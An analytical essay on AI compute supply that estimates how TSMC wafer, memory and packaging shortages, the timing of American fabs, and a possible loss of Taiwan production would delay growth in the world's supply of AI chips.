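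Patel said in *Dylan Patel*, a March 2026 podcast interview, that filling a one-gigawatt data center with Nvidia's newest chips, called Rubin, takes about 55,000 wafers made with TSMC's 3-nanometer (3nm) process, 6,000 made with its older 5nm process, and 170,000 memory wafers. TSMC could make 160,000 to 175,000 3nm wafers a month by the second quarter of 2026, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026). That would be enough for about three gigawatts of Rubin chips a month if none of those wafers went to phones or laptops.

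Until recently, AI companies could get more wafers by outbidding phone makers. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its leading-edge logic.

That reserve is running out. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) expected AI to take just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3nm output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. They wrote that TSMC could not add capacity because it had no free cleanroom space for more machines, and that it would be unable to meet demand fully for two years. Their employer, SemiAnalysis, which Patel runs, sells supply-chain data to investors and chip companies, so it profits from interest in shortages, but other sources agree with it about this shortage.

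By late 2026 all three inputs were short. In September, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight as AWS, MediaTek, TPU shift* that TSMC lacked capacity in its two newest processes and in packaging. In November, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relayed a report that TSMC was considering making memory at Nvidia's request. In December, EconoTimes reported in *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026) that the chip designer Broadcom was also short of circuit boards and optical parts.

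Memory and leading-edge wafers are probably in the shortest supply. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) projects that the memory shortage will continue through 2027. Packaging constraints had been easing in early 2026, and Chiam and colleagues point out that TSMC plans its packaging capacity around the number of wafers it can make. A packaging shortage may therefore partly reflect the wafer shortage.

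Power is more a local problem than a global limit. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that customers were short of chips, not electricity. TSMC has an interest in reassuring investors about demand, but it also has a strong reason to get this right, since it would be left with empty fabs if it were wrong. It sent a team to the United States to check on power supplies and data center construction. 박 (2026) reported in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* that in October 2026 TSMC still found that demand exceeded supply and expected 2027 to be tighter.

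| Input | Share used by the four largest AI chip designers, 2025 | Late 2026 | What adding more requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic wafers | About 12% | Short | A new fab, two to three years |
| High-bandwidth memory | Over 90% | Short, probably through 2027 | New memory cleanrooms |
| Advanced packaging | Over 90% | Short | A simpler plant than a fab |
| Power and data centers | Not applicable | Tight in places | Often less than a year for a data center |

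Fab construction has become more important to AI because fabs take much longer to build than data centers. According to Patel, Amazon has built a data center in eight months, but a chipmaker that discovers a shortage of cleanroom space has to wait several times as long.

### How fast supply is growing

In October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimated in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it had grown about sixfold. Epoch AI found some signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between generations of chips. The Nvidia figures it used did not yet include any Rubin sales.

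New fabs explain only part of this growth. TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year, 박 reports. The rest of the growth came from giving AI a larger share of the wafers and getting more computing power out of each one. For example, Broadcom, which helps make Google's AI chips, shipped about 65 percent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their combined computing power doubled because of better designs.

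AI's share of TSMC's 3nm output has little room left to grow. Going from 60 to 86 percent multiplies AI's wafers by 1.4. Going from 86 to 100 percent would multiply them by less than 1.2, and the share could not rise any further after that. After 2027, growth will have to come from better chips, newer processes and new buildings, so compute supply will depend more on fab schedules than it has so far.

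### The American share

The United States made no leading-edge logic or memory chips in 2022. Todd Fisher, the CHIPS program's former chief investment officer, told Statecraft that the country was on target to make 20 percent of the world's leading-edge logic by the end of the decade. He expected it to make up to 10 percent of leading-edge memory by the mid-2030s.

No official source gives the current American share of advanced wafer production, so this is a rough count. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 works out to about 280,000 wafers a month worldwide for processes from 3nm to 5nm. Borecraft's blog post *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026) puts TSMC's newer 2nm process at around 90,000 a month by the end of 2026, but cites estimates as high as 140,000. Assuming TSMC's first Arizona fab makes 20,000 wafers a month, it has about 5 percent of the total. Adding Intel's Fab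 52 at its reported maximum of 40,000 would raise the American share to about 15 percent. The 5 percent figure is more useful for AI because outside companies' AI chips mostly come from TSMC, and Fab 52 opened only in October 2025 and may be well below its maximum.

The American share of leading-edge memory is probably still close to zero, because Micron doesn't expect the first wafers from its new Idaho fab until mid-2027. The New York fab isn't due until late 2030, so the share at the end of the decade should be well below Fisher's 10 percent.

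His 20 percent for logic is possible but optimistic. TSMC has since raised its planned American investment from $165 billion to $265 billion, but it is also expanding quickly in Taiwan. 张 reports that it plans to build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants there over the next few years, and five or six plants abroad. Even if four of the foreign plants were in the United States, they would make up just over a fifth of the new plants, and nearly all of the existing ones are in Taiwan. TSMC's American share would then stay below 20 percent in 2030, and the United States would reach the target only if Intel and Samsung also filled their fabs.

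TrendForce reports a higher figure from the City of Phoenix, which says Arizona will have about 30 percent of TSMC's capacity for 2nm and newer processes once the company has finished all its announced projects. That figure covers only one company's newest lines, and it has no date.

### How much a late fab delays supply

On a growing supply curve, a missing share is equivalent to a delay. If supply doubles every *T* months, then after *t* months it is

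$$S(t) = S_0 \, 2^{t/T}$$

Suppose a missing fab removes a share *s* of supply. The amount left, (1 − *s*)*S*(*t*), is what the world would have had *d* months earlier, so (1 − *s*)*S*(*t*) = *S*(*t* − *d*). Solving for *d* gives

$$d = -T \log_2(1 - s)$$

With the nine-month doubling time, losing 5 percent of supply sets supply back by 0.7 months, and losing 20 percent sets it back by 2.9 months. The delay is longer when supply grows more slowly, because the same gap takes longer to make up.

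| Share of supply missing | Doubling every 9 months | Every 15 months | Every 25 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7 months | 1.1 months | 1.9 months |
| 10% | 1.4 months | 2.3 months | 3.8 months |
| 20% | 2.9 months | 4.8 months | 8.0 months |
| 50% | 9 months | 15 months | 25 months |

The slower columns show what could happen if wafers alone limited supply. With assumed annual growth of 25 percent in leading-edge wafer output and 40 percent in computing power per wafer, supply would double about every 15 months. If wafer output stopped growing and computing power per wafer still rose 40 percent a year, supply would double about every 25 months. The nine-month figure comes from years when AI companies could still get wafers that would otherwise have gone to phone chips, so it may not hold for 2028 or later.

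A delay reduces chip production only until the fab opens, and its effect on the total stock of chips then shrinks. If a fab that would provide 5 percent of supply opened two years late, the world's stock of AI chips would be about 4 percent smaller at opening than without the delay. A year later, the gap would be under 2 percent, because so many newer chips would have been added to the stock.

The share *s* should count only the supply that AI loses, which may be less than the fab's output. Suppose a missing fab would have made 20,000 3nm wafers a month. In 2026, customers outside AI use about 67,000 a month, so TSMC could make up the whole loss by selling them less. Chiam and colleagues expect those customers' share of 3nm wafers to fall to 14 percent in 2027, which at mid-2026 capacity would be about 23,000 a month, barely enough to cover the loss. If AI had to bear the whole loss, it would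 lose about 12 percent of its 3nm wafers, equivalent to a delay of seven weeks. If memory were the scarcest input, AI would lose nothing, because there would have been no memory to pair with the extra wafers.

The formula also depends on everything else growing as usual. It therefore works for a problem at one fab, such as a wetlands review, but not for one that delays fabs everywhere, such as a shortage of chipmaking machines. If the doubling time rose from nine months to 12 for two years, supply would end up six months behind, twice the delay from losing every American fab in 2030.

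### How forecasts have treated construction time

Most published forecasts of AI computing power extend a trend and don't model fabs. For example, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which predates the current wafer shortage, found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months and projected that the largest one in 2030 would need two million chips and nine gigawatts of power. It forecast from past growth in chip production that the chips would be available, and it treated power as the more serious obstacle.

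So far that projection has been too low. The record for computing capacity in one data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. From September 2024 to June 2026, capacity that doubles every seven months grows eightfold, while capacity that doubles every nine months grows fivefold. The record for a single site is a poor measure of world supply, though, because it can rise when companies put more of their chips in one place. The forecast's account of the obstacles is also out of date, since chips have become scarcer than power.

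Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. In the estimates Epoch AI uses, TSMC's packaging capacity rose from roughly 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later, nearly a fivefold increase in about the time it takes to build one fab. A forecast that packaging would hold back AI for years would therefore have been wrong.

The chipmakers' own forecasts did the most to cause the present shortage. The AI boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending didn't pass its previous peak until 2025, as Chiam and colleagues note. The company was still trimming its plans in July 2023. Because construction takes two to three years, the buildings it chose not to start then were unavailable in 2026. Rißka adds in *TSMC, Samsung und Intel* that the other chipmakers couldn't fill the gap, because Samsung had missed its chance to expand and Intel had postponed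 its own expansion. The delayed fabs in Ohio and Texas might have helped by 2026 if designers had been willing to trust Intel's and Samsung's processes with their AI chips, but few had done so by then.

The choice of trend also matters more than any single fab. An earlier estimate from Epoch AI put growth in total available computing power at 3.3 times a year since 2022, a period that includes the surge of 2023. Over two years, that rate gives an elevenfold increase, while the newer rate of 2.5 gives about sixfold. The difference equals seven months of growth at the newer rate. A forecaster could easily pick either estimate, although the earlier one covers all chips in use and the newer one covers new sales.

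Forecasters now pay more attention to construction. Chiam and colleagues derive their forecast of a two-year shortage from the cleanroom space TSMC will have. The research firm Omdia expects shortages of memory, packaging and leading-edge wafers until at least 2027, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI bottlenecks set to continue until 2027, Omdia says* (2026). In October 2026 TSMC added another 3nm fab to its plans for Tainan, with production due in the first half of 2028, which fits a shortage lasting about that long.

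Patel expects extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines to become the main limit by 2028 or 2029. ASML, their only maker, can build about 70 a year now and will build a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade. Patel expects chipmakers to own about 700 by then. At three and a half machines per gigawatt, chipmakers could make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made nothing else.

That ceiling is roughly compatible with Epoch AI's trend. Patel puts new AI capacity in the United States in 2026 at about 20 gigawatts. To reach 200 gigawatts a year by 2030, annual additions would have to grow 1.8 times a year. For computing power to keep growing 2.5 times a year, chips would also have to provide about 40 percent more computing power per watt each year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* implies a similar improvement at the largest sites, where computing capacity has doubled every seven months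 and power use every 10 months. This calculation somewhat overstates the possible growth, because the starting figure excludes other countries and the ceiling sets nothing aside for phones.

The ceiling also doesn't account for the buildings needed to house the machines. At 55,000 3nm wafers per gigawatt, 200 gigawatts would take 11 million wafers a year, more than five times TSMC's 3nm capacity in mid-2026. To use those machines in 2030, chipmakers have to start building most of the cleanrooms by about 2027. But if machines become scarcer than cleanrooms, a delay to an American fab will matter less, because TSMC could install the machines somewhere else.

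### From announced dates to probabilities

A forecaster who wants to include fabs should treat an announced date as the early end of a range. Suppose a chipmaker announces on January 1, 2027 that a new American fab will start volume production in 36 months. If its delays resemble those of rail projects, which were used earlier as a stand-in for fabs, it has about a 60 percent chance of starting by the end of 2030, at most a year late. The record of the eight American fabs with comparable dates puts the chance at about 40 percent, since two were on time and about half slipped by at least 60 percent of the planned period. Both figures are linear interpolations between known points. The 60 percent figure is suitable for a fab that the company's board has approved and funded, and the 40 percent figure for one that has only been announced in a press release.

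Forecasters should then change the estimate as the site progresses and if the fab gains or loses a major customer. TSMC took about two years to go from the first tools to volume production at its first Arizona fab and plans to take about one at its second. If a fab is scheduled to start production within 12 months and has no tools yet, it will almost certainly be late.

A new fab adds to computing supply only some months after it starts volume production. Logic wafers leave the fab about 16 weeks before the finished AI chips ship, according to Epoch AI. TSMC's second Arizona fab should start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, so its first chips would reach customers around the end of that year. A new fab also runs below capacity at first. Suppose the 36-month fab would supply 4 percent of the world's AI chips at full capacity. If it has a 50 percent chance of being open at the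 end of 2030 and would be running at half capacity by then, the forecast for that date should include 1 percent of world supply from that fab.

Delays at different fabs tend to happen together, so a simulation shouldn't draw each one independently. If three fabs each have a 50 percent chance of being late and their delays are unrelated, all three will be late 12.5 percent of the time. If weak demand causes every delay and affects all three fabs at once, all three will be late 50 percent of the time, though the average loss is the same. Weak demand also means that customers want fewer chips, so these delays do less harm at the time than delays caused by a shortage of electricians during a boom. They do harm later if demand recovers faster than companies can build.

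### If every new American fab is a year late

The effect on world supply depends on how much capacity the United States was due to add that year. This example assumes that the US share of leading-edge logic capacity rises steadily from 5 percent in 2026 to Fisher's 20 percent in 2030, and that total world capacity grows 25 percent a year. If every new American fab is a year late, the country will have in 2030 the capacity it had planned for 2029. That would be 13 percent of the planned world total instead of 20, leaving world capacity 7 percent below plan. If supply doubles every nine months, this shortfall would set world supply back a little under one month. If wafers alone limited supply and it doubled every 15 months, the setback would be about a month and a half.

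Labor rules could cause only a small part of even that. If project labor agreements made every new American fab three months late, a little under 2 percent of supply would be missing and computing power would arrive about a week later worldwide. If the agreements saved three months, as they might where local unions have enough qualified members, it would arrive about a week earlier. Either effect is too small to see in a forecast that can shift by seven months depending on which trend is used.

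### If production stops in Taiwan

A war, blockade or large earthquake in Taiwan could remove most of the world's leading-edge logic capacity at once. Suppose that in 2030 Taiwan has 70 percent of capacity, the United States 20 percent and other countries 10 percent. Losing Taiwan would leave 30 percent. If chipmakers had built the American fabs in Taiwan instead, only 10 percent would be left, so building them in the United States would triple the surviving supply.

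| Missing American capacity | Share of normal world supply | Delay | Share of supply without Taiwan | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large fab | 5% | 0.7 months | 17% | 2.4 months |
| One year's slip at every new fab | 7% | 0.9 months | 23% | 3.4 months |
| All American fabs | 20% | 2.9 months | 67% | 14.3 months |

The delays calculated for the scenario without Taiwan are too short, because the calculation still uses a nine-month doubling time. Chipmaking machines contain chips from Taiwan, as Patel points out, so growth elsewhere would slow too. The shares of supply lost are more reliable. Without Taiwan, a one-year delay at American fabs would remove more than three times as large a share of the available supply as it normally would.

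Patel is more pessimistic. He thinks losing Taiwan would cut new supply at the end of the decade from hundreds of gigawatts a year to 10 or 20, which would come from Intel and Samsung. That is 5 to 10 percent of his 200-gigawatt ceiling, compared with the 30 percent assumed here. Much of the difference seems to be TSMC's Arizona campus, which he doesn't count as surviving capacity. He expects that rebuilding TSMC's production in a place like Arizona would take a long time, even if its engineers escaped.

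Whether Arizona could keep producing AI chips on its own may matter more than how many fabs it has. In July 2026 TSMC was still preparing the site for its first advanced packaging plant there, and Amkor's plant nearby isn't due until 2028. Until one of them opens, Arizona's AI chips depend largely on packaging lines in Taiwan. Some Amazon and Google chips already use Intel's packaging method, but moving a chip to a different method takes time. In a Taiwan crisis, an Arizona fab with no packaging to replace Taiwan's would add wafers but almost no AI chips, because the scarcest input limits supply. A late packaging plant could then reduce the supply of computing power as much as several late fabs would, although a packaging plant is simpler to build than a fab.
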